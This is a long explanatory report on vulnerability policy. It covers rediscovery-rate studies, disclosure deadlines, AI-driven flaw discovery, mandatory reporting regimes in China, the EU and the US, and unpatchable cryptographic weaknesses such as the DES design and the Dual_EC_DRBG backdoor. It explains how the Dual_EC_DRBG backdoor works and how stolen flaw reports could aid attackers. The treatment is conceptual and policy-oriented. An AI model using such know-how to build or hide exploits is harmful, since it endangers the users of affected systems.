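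Ozment could count only flaws that people had reported. In 2017 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published Ablon and Bogart's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study of flaws that their finders had kept to themselves. Ablon and Bogart obtained records of 207 zero-day exploits, dating from 2002 to 2016, from a private research group they call BUSBY. They thought the collection fairly representative of what a sophisticated state might hold.

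*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* checked which of the flaws behind BUSBY's exploits had become public and when. For each year, it counted the share of the stock that other people had found and disclosed, then removed those exploits before counting the next year. The median share was 5.76% for one-year periods and 0.87% for 90-day periods. Over the whole 14 years, about 40% of the flaws became public, including a few that BUSBY published itself.

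For 127 of the exploits, Ablon and Bogart could also estimate a lifespan. The average was 6.9 years, with a margin of error from 5.4 to 8.8, because many of the flaws were still secret when the study ended. A quarter of the exploits lasted no more than about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Nothing about a flaw, such as its type or whether the program's code was public, reliably predicted whether its exploit would be short-lived or long-lived.

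The shortest-lived quarter of exploits deserves more attention than the average. Losing 25% of exploits in 1.51 years is equivalent to losing about 17% a year, three times the headline rate of 5.7%. The two rates differ partly because the lifespan calculation left out exploits whose status was uncertain and those that stopped working when the software's maker rewrote the code, whereas the yearly count kept them in the total. The 5.7% is also a median, and some years were much worse. An agency that applied it to a flaw found last week would probably underestimate the chance of someone else finding the same flaw.

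Hanno Böck, who writes about computer security, raises the more basic objection that RAND could see only the flaws that became public, not the zero-days that other groups kept secret. If a Chinese agency had held the same exploit since 2010 and used it carefully, RAND would have counted the flaw as undiscovered. The 5.7% is therefore better read as a minimum.

### Duplicate reports in public projects

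Herr and colleagues, by contrast, studied 2,679 serious flaws that people had reported to four software projects. They counted a flaw as rediscovered when two different parties reported it before the patch came out.

| Software | Serious flaws | Reported by more than one party | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android, 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox, 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
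| OpenSSL, 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These are the figures from October 2017. The first version of the paper, published that July, gave 15% to 20% a year, a range people still quote. Herr and colleagues lowered it after finding that some of Chrome's "duplicates" were repeat reports by one person or by Google's automatic testing system. The OpenSSL figure is the least reliable. It counts two duplicates and omits Heartbleed, the most famous rediscovery, because the project's records credit only Mehta.

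The two studies' results differ partly because they looked at different flaws. BUSBY chose flaws that it could turn into working exploits, and about 60% were in closed-source software, mostly Microsoft's. Herr and colleagues included every serious report, whether or not the flaw could be exploited. Many people search Chrome and Android for rewards, often with fuzzers, programs that feed junk data to software until it crashes. Two people with similar fuzzers may well hit the same crash, while a professional who reads the code by hand may find something that a fuzzer would miss. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes, received duplicates for 16.9% of its most severe flaws and 28.1% of those one level down, which fits this explanation.

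The studies also missed different people. RAND missed anyone who found a flaw and kept it secret, and Herr and colleagues missed anyone who did not report to the maker, which includes nearly all attackers. Herr and colleagues also stopped counting rediscoveries of a flaw once it was patched. If Google fixed a Chrome flaw in three weeks, nobody could rediscover it in month six. When a government keeps a flaw secret, others have years to find it, so 12.7% probably understates the risk for an unpatched flaw of the same kind.

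Neither study measures the flaws that governments actually hold. The Shadow Brokers leak provides some evidence, since someone else had already found one of the five serious flaws in it (20%), but Herr and colleagues rightly warn against relying on a sample of five. They also removed from their paper a calculation that applied their rediscovery rates to the NSA's stock of flaws.

### What the rates mean for secrets and deadlines

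If the chance of rediscovery in any year is r, and r stays constant, the chance that someone rediscovers a flaw within t years is

1 − (1 − r)^t

At RAND's rate of 5.7% a year, the chance over seven years is 1 − 0.943⁷, or about 34%. The table gives the results for other rates and periods. The 80% rate is invented to show the effect of a much higher rate.

| Yearly rate | Within 30 days | Within 90 days | Within 7 years |
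|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (Ablon and Bogart) | 0.5% | 1.4% | 34% |
| 12.7% (Herr and colleagues, revised) | 1.1% | 3.3% | 61% |
| 17.5% (middle of their first range) | 1.6% | 4.6% | 74% |
| 80% (illustration only) | 12% | 33% | over 99.9% |

An agency that keeps a flaw for seven years will probably still be the only one that knows about it if the rate is 5.7%, but probably not if it is 17.5%. Assuming secret attacks would do as much damage as public ones, Rescorla's inequality favours keeping the flaw secret at the lower rate and telling the maker at the higher one. A government would also have to count the value of the intelligence in favour of secrecy and the risk of theft in favour of telling the maker.

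At the measured rates, cutting a disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30, as Anthropic is about to do for serious flaws, would prevent between one and three rediscoveries per hundred flaws. If 80% of flaws were rediscovered within a year, it would prevent about twenty. On these numbers, fear of rediscovery justifies the shorter deadlines only if the rediscovery rate has risen a great deal since 2017.

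But the formula is wrong about the first few weeks. In Herr and colleagues' data, more than 60% of the rediscoveries recorded within a year came in the first month:

| Software | Recorded within 1 month | Recorded within 3 months | Formula's figure for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 6.9% | 9.5% | 2.8% |
| Android | 13.9% | 20.2% | 5.9% |

Patches cut off later reports, which explains some of this early peak. The rest makes sense if some flaws are harder to find than others, because other people find the easy ones almost at once and those that remain after the first months are mostly hard to find.

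Anthropic explains its old 90-day deadline by saying that a flaw could once be expected to stay private for months, but this was already untrue for a fifth of serious Android flaws in 2016. A 30-day deadline would not prevent rediscoveries in the first month, when most of them happened. Moving from 90 days to 30 would have avoided about 3 rediscoveries per hundred Chrome flaws and 6 per hundred Android flaws, if the makers had patches ready by then.

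### Do AI models find the same flaws as one another?

AI could make rediscovery more likely in two ways. First, attackers with models may find more flaws. If they find 500 of the 1,000 flaws in Rescorla's pool instead of 50, the chance that they find any particular one rises from 5% to 50%, even if they search at random. Second, their searches may not be random, because two people who give the same model the same code and a similar request may get much the same list of flaws. The pool would also shrink faster, so each repair would be more likely to deprive an attacker of a flaw.

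Anthropic reported that rediscovery is rising but gave no figure. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit flaws, and which types they discover. Faster discovery makes people searching the same code more likely to find the same flaws, but it doesn't by itself show how often they do.

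*Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (oss-security, 2026), a mailing-list discussion about open-source software, provides more direct evidence. Some participants proposed treating any flaw found with a language model as already public. Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at Red Hat, supported the proposal, saying that several independent groups using models were reporting the same flaws to Red Hat during the agreed period of secrecy. Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that "maybe a third" of the project's valid security flaws were being reported more than once.

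Bagnall's figure is an informal estimate for one project, but it is the closest thing to a rate for 2026. It is well above the 2017 figure of 12.7%. If the repeat reports came within about 90 days, it would match the 80% row in the table of yearly rates, which would make that row more plausible.

A contributor from a company called ROI AI disagreed, having sent about a dozen reports to one major project without anyone yet calling one a duplicate. If a third of that project's flaws were attracting duplicates, the chance of twelve reports in a row without one would be less than 1 in 100. Either overlap varies a lot between projects or the maintainers had not finished checking. The same contributor argued that duplicates help maintainers decide which flaws to fix first, as Herr and colleagues had suggested in 2017.

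Weaker models can also find some of the flaws that stronger ones find. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay by Schneier and David Lie, reports that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published Mythos findings with smaller, cheaper models that anyone can use. This suggests that withholding the strongest model does not keep all its discoveries out of reach. But Aisle worked from published results, and recognising a flaw that someone has already described is easier than finding it among millions of lines of code. The test therefore cannot show how often an attacker with a small model would have found the same flaws without that help.

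Tests that repeat the same search suggest that the chance of finding a flaw again depends on the flaw. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran 300 scans to see whether models reported the same problems each time they were given the same code and instructions. The models were consistent about the known flaws in the benchmark, but their additional reports varied heavily between runs. Some of those additional reports may have been false alarms. PentesterLab (2026) describes a test by the security firm Aikido, which ran ten models three times each on 32 recently disclosed flaws. A single run often missed flaws that another run found, and combining three runs substantially improved the results for most models.

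Such variation helps somewhat to keep a flaw secret from an attacker who runs a model once. It helps much less against an attacker who can pay for a hundred runs, or against a hundred attackers who each pay for one. A program's rediscovery rate may therefore come to depend mainly on how much computing power people use to search it. Heavily searched software such as PHP, where two firms found the same critical flaw this year, would have a high rate, while an obscure industrial controller might still have a low one.

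Large software projects could properly measure rediscovery for 2026 using records they already keep. Herr and colleagues got their figures from such records, which include the date of each report and mark duplicates. Anthropic must have some count of its own behind the statement that rediscovery is rising.

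## What happens when the law makes firms report vulnerabilities to the state?

A government can learn about vulnerabilities by finding them, buying them, or ordering companies to report the ones they know about. China has required such reports since September 2021. The European Union has required them since September 2026, but only for flaws that attackers are already using. The United States opened Gold Eagle, a voluntary clearinghouse for flaws found with AI, in July 2026.

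Suppose the maker of Ferry, the invented file-transfer program, sells it in China, the European Union and the United States. It learns of the flaw on 1 March and needs until 31 March to release a patch. Under the Chinese rules it must tell the industry ministry by 3 March, so officials know about the flaw four weeks before users do. European law requires a report only if the maker learns that someone is exploiting the flaw, and then within 24 hours. In the United States, reporting the flaw to Gold Eagle is voluntary.

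| | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Makers of network products | Makers of connected hardware and software | Anyone who chooses to |
| What | Every vulnerability in their products | Vulnerabilities that attackers are using, and severe security incidents | Mainly flaws found with AI |
| How fast | 2 days | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a final report | No deadline |
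| To whom | The industry ministry | A national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | A platform run by CERT/CC, for a clearinghouse in the Treasury |
| May the state use the flaw for attack? | No ban on state use, and bodies tied to state hackers have access | No express ban | No ban in the order that created it, but a 2015 law limits the use of some reports |

### China's two-day rule

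China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and two other agencies issued the rules on 12 July 2021, to take effect on 1 September (Duan and Xie, 2021). The rules have an ordinary stated purpose, which is to make sure that makers get flaws patched and published in good time and that users get help protecting themselves (Mok, 2021, *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*). According to the law firm Garrigues, a maker that learns of a flaw must verify it, warn the supplier if the flaw is in a bought-in component, report it to the ministry within two days, fix it and tell users how to install the fix.

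The rules also restrict researchers who find flaws. *Sleight of hand*, an Atlantic Council report (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), explains that they may not publish a flaw before a patch exists unless they coordinate with the maker and the ministry. They may not release exploit code or exaggerate how serious a flaw is. They also may not share details of an unpublished flaw with anyone abroad except the product's maker, so a researcher in Shanghai can report a Windows flaw to Microsoft but cannot ask CERT/CC to mediate.

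Many Western software makers would welcome some of this. In 2001, Scott Culp of Microsoft asked researchers to stop publishing exploit code. The law is unusual in giving the state a report of every flaw before the patch is released. Researchers can't avoid this by telling only the maker, because a maker that does business in China must pass the report on.

It is less clear who besides makers must report. Garrigues describes a duty on suppliers, while Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, describes one on network operators. Cary and Del Rosso think companies must also report flaws in products they use but don't make.

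China had been planning the rules for at least two years when they came out. DigiChina's *Chinese Rules for Managing Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Published in Draft Form* (2019) translates a draft from June 2019, whose stated purpose was to implement the Cybersecurity Law. China's legislature had passed that law in November 2016, six months before WannaCry. Foreign companies could comment on the draft. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2019) objected that fixed repair deadlines would force makers to fix flaws in the order they arrived instead of fixing the most dangerous first. The final rules require only timely repair.

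Cary and Del Rosso trace the attitude behind the rules to 2017, when China stopped its researchers from travelling to foreign hacking contests, where they had been winning large prizes for finding flaws in common products. The head of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 said that year that vulnerabilities were "important strategic resources" and should stay in China. This points to a long-standing policy of collecting flaws as the cause of the rules, rather than any one attack or foreign tool.

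### Alibaba and Log4Shell

The best-known test of the rules came within three months with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j. Log4j is a free component that Java programs use to record events, such as a failed login. In some versions, an attacker who got a program to record a specially written line of text could make that program fetch and run code from the attacker's server. Log4j was inside so many products that many companies did not know they had it.

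Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division, followed ordinary coordinated disclosure and reported the flaw on 24 November 2021 to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains Log4j. Details became public on 9 December, and attackers were soon exploiting the flaw worldwide. The ministry said it heard of it that same day, from another organisation. Chinese media reported on 22 December that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in its platform for sharing information on threats. Alibaba replied that it had not realised at first how serious the flaw was.

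If Alibaba had reported Log4Shell within two days, the ministry would have known about the flaw, one of the most dangerous in years, 13 days before the public did. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated Log4Shell, warned of this kind of head start in 2022.

The episode leaves unclear what the rules require, because Log4j was Apache's product and the ministry suspended a partnership instead of imposing a fine. Cary and Del Rosso cautiously infer from the suspension that companies must also report flaws in other people's code. Chinese companies had reason to draw the same conclusion, however the rules are worded, since reporting too much does them little harm.

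### Do the reports reach state hackers?

The rules require the ministry to share the reports it receives with the Ministry of Public Security and with CNCERT/CC, China's national response team. Cary and Del Rosso found that CNCERT/CC gives partner organisations access to its vulnerability database so that they can build protections into their products. One partner is the Beijing office of the 13th Bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy service. Another is Beijing Topsec, a military contractor that investigators connected to the theft of records from the American insurer Anthem. A third is a centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that studies both attack and defence.

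This shows that people who work on attacks can get the reports, but not how often they use them. No public account traces a particular flaw from a maker's mandatory report to a Chinese attack.

The evidence is stronger for flaws that the state collects by other routes. The Ministry of State Security requires 151 security companies to contribute flaws to its own database as a condition of partnership. Cary and Del Rosso count at least 1,955 flaws a year from this source, at least 141 of them critical, and judge that the ministry almost certainly evaluates them for use in attacks. In 2017 the security firm Recorded Future found signs that the database's operators were holding back critical flaws while hackers used them. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), a report to Congress by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, likewise found that the ministry exploits flaws submitted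 to the government. This evidence makes it plausible that the ministry uses the compulsory reports in the same way. But the 151 companies' contributions do not come from the 2021 rules, and the practice Recorded Future described began before those rules existed.

Microsoft made the most direct claim about the 2021 rules when its *Digital Defense Report* for 2022 said that Chinese groups were using more zero-days and that the rules were a "likely" cause. Cary and Del Rosso point out that less than a year of data is too little to show a trend. One of Microsoft's own examples, a flaw in a file-transfer product called Serv-U, also fits the claim badly, because attackers were exploiting it in July 2021, before the rules took effect. Microsoft's suspicion deserves some weight because the company sees a great deal of hacking, but it had no access to the ministry's records, and Chinese groups may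 instead have been getting better at finding flaws.

Microsoft later acted on the suspicion. After Chinese groups attacked its SharePoint software in July 2025, it investigated whether its programme for warning security firms about coming patches had leaked. In August, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft would stop sending sample exploit code to participants in countries that require firms to report vulnerabilities to the government. Chinese defenders lost some early help because of a rule ostensibly meant to protect them.

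The rules may have harmed Chinese users in another way. CNCERT/CC published fewer flaws in its database after September 2021, and its notices about industrial control systems had nearly stopped by 2022. Cary and Del Rosso think CNCERT/CC was probably waiting for patches. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, found no sign that disclosure by Chinese firms changed around the launch of Anthropic's AI model Mythos.

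A stolen or borrowed flaw is useful to an attacker only until users install the patch. In the Ferry example, that gave the attacker a head start of 28 days. Writing a reliable exploit used to take weeks, which left little of that time for spying, but an AI model needs only hours, which leaves nearly all of it. The same two-day reporting rule therefore helps an attacker more in 2026 than it did in 2021, unless makers also patch faster.

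### Europe's 24 hours

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for almost all connected products, from baby monitors to operating systems. Most of it applies from December 2027, but its reporting rules, in Article 14, have applied since 11 September 2026 and cover products already on sale.

A maker must report any "actively exploited" vulnerability in its product. Under the Act, a vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it on a system without the owner's permission. For Ferry, the duty would begin when, say, a hospital sent the maker convincing traces of a break-in.

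1. Within 24 hours of becoming aware, the maker sends an early warning. It names the member states where it knows the product is on sale.
2. Within 72 hours, it describes the product, the general nature of the flaw and the exploit, and anything that it or its users can do in the meantime. It also says how sensitive the information is.
3. Within 14 days after a fix or workaround is available, it sends a final report on how severe the flaw is, what is known about the attacker, and the security update.

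The maker must report severe incidents that affect a product's security, such as a break-in to the system that builds its updates, in the same first two stages, then send a final report within a month of the second. It must also tell affected users. Breaking the reporting rules can cost it €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Small firms cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour limit.

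The maker files the report through a single platform, which sends it at the same time to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to the response team in the country where the maker has its main European base. That team then passes it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold.

A defender of the rule can argue that keeping a flaw secret does little to protect users once an attacker knows about it. The attacker may next target a hospital in Portugal, and the Portuguese response team can warn the hospital only if someone tells the team about the flaw. A maker whose product is under attack has commercial reasons to stay quiet until the patch is ready.

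The Commission's original proposal, of September 2022, also had a 24-hour limit. In October 2023 some fifty specialists, from Google, the security firm ESET, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and elsewhere, signed an open letter against the reporting requirement. They warned that dozens of government agencies would get a running list of unpatched flaws, which spies could misuse and criminals would try to steal. They also feared that officials who learned of a flaw too early would interfere with cooperation between researcher and maker. They asked the EU to drop the requirement. Failing that, they wanted it to forbid agencies to use the reports for intelligence, surveillance or attack, let makers report within 72 hours after a fix was public, and exempt good-faith research from reporting.

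The EU accepted part of this. The final Act's preamble exempts flaws that people discover in good-faith testing. The national team may delay passing on a report for as long as strictly necessary, for instance while a coordinated disclosure is under way. In particularly exceptional cases, ENISA at first receives only general information about the product and the exploit. But the Act kept the 24-hour deadline and the duty to report before a patch exists, and it does not expressly ban using the reports for attacks.

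It is unclear how much of this was a response to the letter, because the Council, which represents the member states, had already proposed in July 2023 to send reports to national teams and to collect them in stages. The letter may have strengthened the case for the delays and for the research exemption, which negotiators agreed on at the end of November.

The missing ban matters because some national response teams are less independent than others. Hungary set up its team inside the Special Service for National Security, and the Hungarian government has admitted buying Pegasus, spyware that breaks into phones through unpatched flaws. If another member state did the same, it could receive a report about a phone flaw from a maker based there, and the Act would not forbid it from trying the flaw out.

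Still, the EU's list would be far shorter than China's. By VulnCheck's estimate, attackers exploit about 1.4% of catalogued vulnerabilities, so a duty to report every flaw would produce roughly seventy times as many reports as a duty to report only exploited ones. The EU's reports also contain less detail, since neither of the first two stages requires an exploit or the faulty lines of code. Leaving those out gave better protection in 2023 than it does now, because a person with a capable AI model may need only the product's name and the general nature of a flaw to find it.

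The first three months provide little evidence to judge by. Counts of exploited flaws give a rough idea of how many reports to expect. Google's count of 141 for January to August averages about 18 a month, while VulnCheck's share implies about 135 a month. Some of those flaws will be in products that the Act does not cover. The Act gives the Commission until 11 September 2028 to report on how well the platform works and whether national teams' delays are slowing the warnings.

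The EU first announced this law in 2021 and adopted it in October 2024, so AI models of the current kind cannot have prompted it. The Commission's memorandum on its proposal cites Pegasus, WannaCry, and the 2021 attack on companies through Kaseya's network-management software. Officials at the time named a foreign tool and several incidents, but as reasons for an Act on product security in general. These examples are therefore weaker evidence about the reporting duty.

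### Gold Eagle

The American clearinghouse is clearly linked to AI. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), refers to new security concerns from advanced AI but doesn't name a model. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that a senior official told reporters at the clearinghouse's launch that new capabilities had made it possible to discover vulnerabilities on an unprecedented scale. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*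 (2026) gives the same explanation.

The order gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form the clearinghouse, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse opened on 14 July, 12 days late. Its tasks are to stop people from scanning the same software twice, find and confirm flaws, decide which to fix first, and help distribute the patches. The White House (2026) says it uses existing powers and resources, so it came with no new law or new money.

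Reports arrive through VINCE, the online platform that CERT/CC already used for coordinated disclosure. If a bank's AI model found the missing check in Ferry, the bank could file a report there. Software would compare the report with others, remove duplicates and rank it, and CERT/CC could then take it to Ferry's maker. The Record reports that engineers from industry and government work on priorities and fixes, and that the clearinghouse will itself search for flaws using closed models such as Mythos.

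Much about the arrangement is still vague. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Gold Eagle* that the White House thanked open-source groups and infrastructure companies without naming them. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that Anthropic was expected to take part. It also reports that the administration had not explained who runs the clearinghouse from day to day, how it protects sensitive reports, or how it fits with CISA's other programmes. By September, the law firm Wiley had reported in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* that the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon manage the clearinghouse together, which only loosely answers the question of who runs it from day to day.

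A month after the launch, Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta and has long worked on disclosure, told Cybersecurity Dive that the clearinghouse could do real good by checking reports and removing duplicates before they reached maintainers. Overloaded projects such as curl have asked for this kind of help. But she doubted that CERT/CC had enough analysts, and without them reports could wait for weeks or months. She also warned that a single database of unpatched flaws is a "juicy target", because a thief could get from it what would otherwise require breaking into a thousand projects and companies. The same objection applies to the European platform, and more strongly to the Chinese one, which should hold far more flaws.

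The clearinghouse can also do little about duplicate scanning by people who never joined it, because researchers around the world will go on testing what they like and reporting to maintainers. Moussouris thought it more realistic to stop government agencies from duplicating one another's scans.

Others questioned whether the government should run it at all. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding-security firm Corridor, said that private companies were already doing the job well and that Congress had assigned the government's part to CISA, which the administration had since cut back. Dan Lorenc of Chainguard was more supportive and saw a useful role in telling people about flaws and what to do about them. Both work for companies in this market, and Chainguard runs its own coordination project, as do the Linux Foundation and IBM with Red Hat. Moussouris's objection to the Treasury is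 harder to attribute to self-interest. Researchers have trusted CERT/CC for decades and have no such relationship with a finance ministry. The administration had some reason to choose the Treasury, since large banks were among the first users of Mythos.

The most common complaint is that Gold Eagle speeds up the wrong step. *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs as saying that federal agencies already miss the deadlines for flaws on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, which has more than 1,600 entries. Better coordination does not provide more engineers to install patches, or more hours when a hospital can switch a system off. These critics mostly work for firms that sell security services, but Verizon's figures on slow patching support their complaint. Gold Eagle could still help somewhat by telling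 a hospital with fifty open flaws which two to fix first.

### Protection for those who report

Because Gold Eagle is voluntary, a company can decide that reporting isn't worth the risk. Pape (2026), in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, cites a lawyer's warning that a bank that submits vulnerabilities could expose itself to action by regulators or lawsuits. A report is evidence that the bank knew of a flaw on a certain date, which could count against the bank if criminals later broke in through that flaw.

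The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes part of this risk. It protects companies from lawsuits over sharing information about threats and vulnerabilities under its terms, and restricts how regulators can use that information. It does not excuse a bank for leaving a known flaw unfixed.

The same law is the closest the United States comes to a rule on using reported vulnerabilities for attack. Federal agencies may use information they receive under it only for listed purposes, chiefly protecting systems and identifying threats and vulnerabilities. The list omits ordinary spying abroad but includes responding to a specific threat of death or serious economic harm, including terrorism, which officials could interpret too broadly. The executive order adds no ban on using the reports for attack, although it gives the NSA a part in setting up the clearinghouse. It also doesn't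 require a reported flaw to go to the maker before any agency uses it, or connect the clearinghouse to the equities process. A sentence in the order could have settled whether agencies may use the reports for attack, and without one, foreign companies have a reason to stay away from the clearinghouse.

The 2015 law lapsed for six weeks after expiring on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since extended it only for short periods. The latest extension runs to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to last until 2035 (DiMolfetta 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) attributes the deadlock to Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the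 responsible committee and insists on adding a provision about speech. An official told The Record that without renewal Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged". If the law lapses again, its limits will still cover information that agencies received before the lapse, but companies will have less reason to send anything new.

### The database that everyone reads

Most hospitals will never see a confidential report to a ministry or clearinghouse. Their scanning software relies on public records, above all the CVE catalogue and NIST's National Vulnerability Database, which has fallen behind on CVE entries. In August 2026 NIST asked the public how to modernise the database.

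Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, replied that AI-driven threats were outpacing the usual ways of managing vulnerabilities, and proposed structural changes to the whole CVE system. The CVE system is a sensible place to start because NIST's database depends on entries that others write. If the company that assigns a CVE number also supplied the severity score and a precise list of affected versions, NIST would have less to do. However, a software maker would then be rating the severity of its own mistakes.

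Congress is considering a different fix, which would write CISA's responsibility for the CVE programme into law. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) links the proposal to the contract that nearly ran out in April 2025. A domestic administrative failure therefore prompted the proposal, a year before Mythos. NIST's request has mixed causes, since its backlog began in 2024 and AI has made it longer. If Gold Eagle works, it will add to the backlog, because each confirmed flaw needs an entry that hospitals can find and understand.

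## What is done when the weakness lies in encryption itself and cannot be patched quickly?

Heartbleed was a mistake in OpenSSL's code. The encryption methods were sound, so OpenSSL's developers could fix the code, and website owners could install the new version and change their keys. A weakness in an encryption method is much harder to deal with, because it affects every product that uses the method and there is no faulty line of code to replace.

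Suppose that Ferry, the invented file-transfer program, uses an elliptic curve to agree on a secret key with each sender's browser. An elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding them. Multiplying a point by a large secret number is easy, but finding the number from the result should be practically impossible. If someone finds a way to do it, Ferry's programmers cannot repair the curve and have to switch to another method, which the browsers must support too. Phones, bank cards and industrial machines that use the same curve also have to change, and some of them have it built into a chip. Then everyone has to switch the old method off, because an attacker can forge signatures that pass on any machine that still accepts it.

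Replacing an encryption method takes years. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, recounts in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that in 2005 the NSA urged organisations to move from RSA, the oldest practical public-key method, to elliptic curves. Ten years later the agency told those that had not moved to save their money and prepare for post-quantum methods, which are meant to resist future quantum computers. NIST published the first post-quantum standards in 2024.

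Old messages are a separate problem. A patch protects the hospital from the day its technicians install it, but a new encryption method does nothing for files the hospital has already sent. A spy agency can record them now and decrypt them later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca put the danger as an inequality:

X + Y > Z

X is the number of years the data must stay secret, Y is the number of years the replacement will take, and Z is the number of years until someone can break the old method. If patient records must stay secret for 30 years and the replacement takes five, the old method has to hold for 35 years. Signatures are less urgent, since a forged one is useful only while machines still trust the method. The American deadlines reflect this. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), an executive order of June 2026 gives agencies until 2030 to change how their most important systems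 agree on keys, until 2031 for signatures, and until 2035 for everything else.

### DES and sixteen years of silence

In the early 1970s the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) asked for a cipher to protect unclassified data. IBM's design became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. The NSA had advised on the design and persuaded IBM that a 56-bit key was long enough. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford estimated that a $20 million machine could try every such key in a day. IBM also kept secret its reasons for the design of the S-boxes, eight tables that scramble the data. Critics suspected that the NSA had hidden a trapdoor in them.

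The truth was nearly the opposite. In 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a technique called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker obtains the encrypted versions of many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, and compares them. Some differences between the encrypted versions appear more often than they would by chance, and these reveal parts of the key. The technique broke many ciphers, but DES resisted it surprisingly well. The attack on full DES needed 2⁴⁷ chosen messages, too many to be practical.

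Don Coppersmith, who had worked on the cipher at IBM, wrote in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that his team knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and designed the cipher's S-boxes to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept the technique secret because it worked against many other ciphers and publishing it would have reduced America's lead in code-breaking.

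This secret exposed people who used ciphers other than DES, since IBM had dealt with the weakness in DES before anyone relied on it. In 1987 the Japanese telephone company NTT published a cipher called FEAL, which Biham and Shamir later broke with differential cryptanalysis. NTT's designers might have avoided the weakness if they had known about the technique, but the NSA would then have had one more strong foreign cipher to deal with.

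DES also had a weakness that was public from the start, but this did not lead to a quick fix. Critics complained in the 1970s that its key was too short. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. NIST approved a successor, AES, in 2001 and did not withdraw DES until 2005.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption also needs random numbers for its keys, and an attacker who can predict them does not have to break the cipher. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four ways of generating random numbers. One of these, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA and used two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, whose origin was not adequately explained.

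In simplified form, the generator holds a secret number s. It outputs s × Q and uses s × P to make its next secret. Suppose that whoever chose the points made P equal to d × Q and kept d. Then

d × (s × Q) = s × P

Anyone who knows d can multiply one output by it, learn the next secret and predict every later output. The real generator drops 16 bits from each output, but an attacker can try all 65,536 possible values for them. Outsiders cannot feasibly calculate d from P and Q.

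Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out at a conference in August 2007. They did not accuse the NSA of knowing d, and NIST kept the generator in its standard. In September 2013, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, newspapers reported that the NSA had worked to insert weaknesses into encryption standards. The New York Times linked those efforts to this generator. Within a week, NIST advised against using the generator, and in April 2014 it removed the generator from a draft of the revised standard.

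Nobody has proved publicly that the NSA held d, but the generator clearly made a convenient back door. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper found unauthorised code in its firewalls. Researchers showed that in 2012 intruders had replaced Juniper's Q with a different point, which would have let anyone who knew the matching d decrypt customers' traffic.

Replacing Dual_EC_DRBG was fairly easy because the same standard contained three other generators. The delay was long because NIST failed to act on a public warning.

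NIST responded to the reports in November 2013 by announcing a review of how it writes encryption standards. An outside panel told it to hire more cryptographers and said it must be able to reject the NSA's advice. In 2016 NIST adopted written procedures that committed it to public drafts, open comment and an account of its dealings with the NSA. The leak clearly led to these rules, but NIST was already holding open contests for new ciphers, one of which produced AES in 2001. The law still requires NIST to consult the NSA.

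### The lattice papers

NIST also held a public contest to choose its post-quantum standards. The main ones are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both depend on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Both standards use structured lattices, whose repeating patterns make the calculations faster but might help an attacker.

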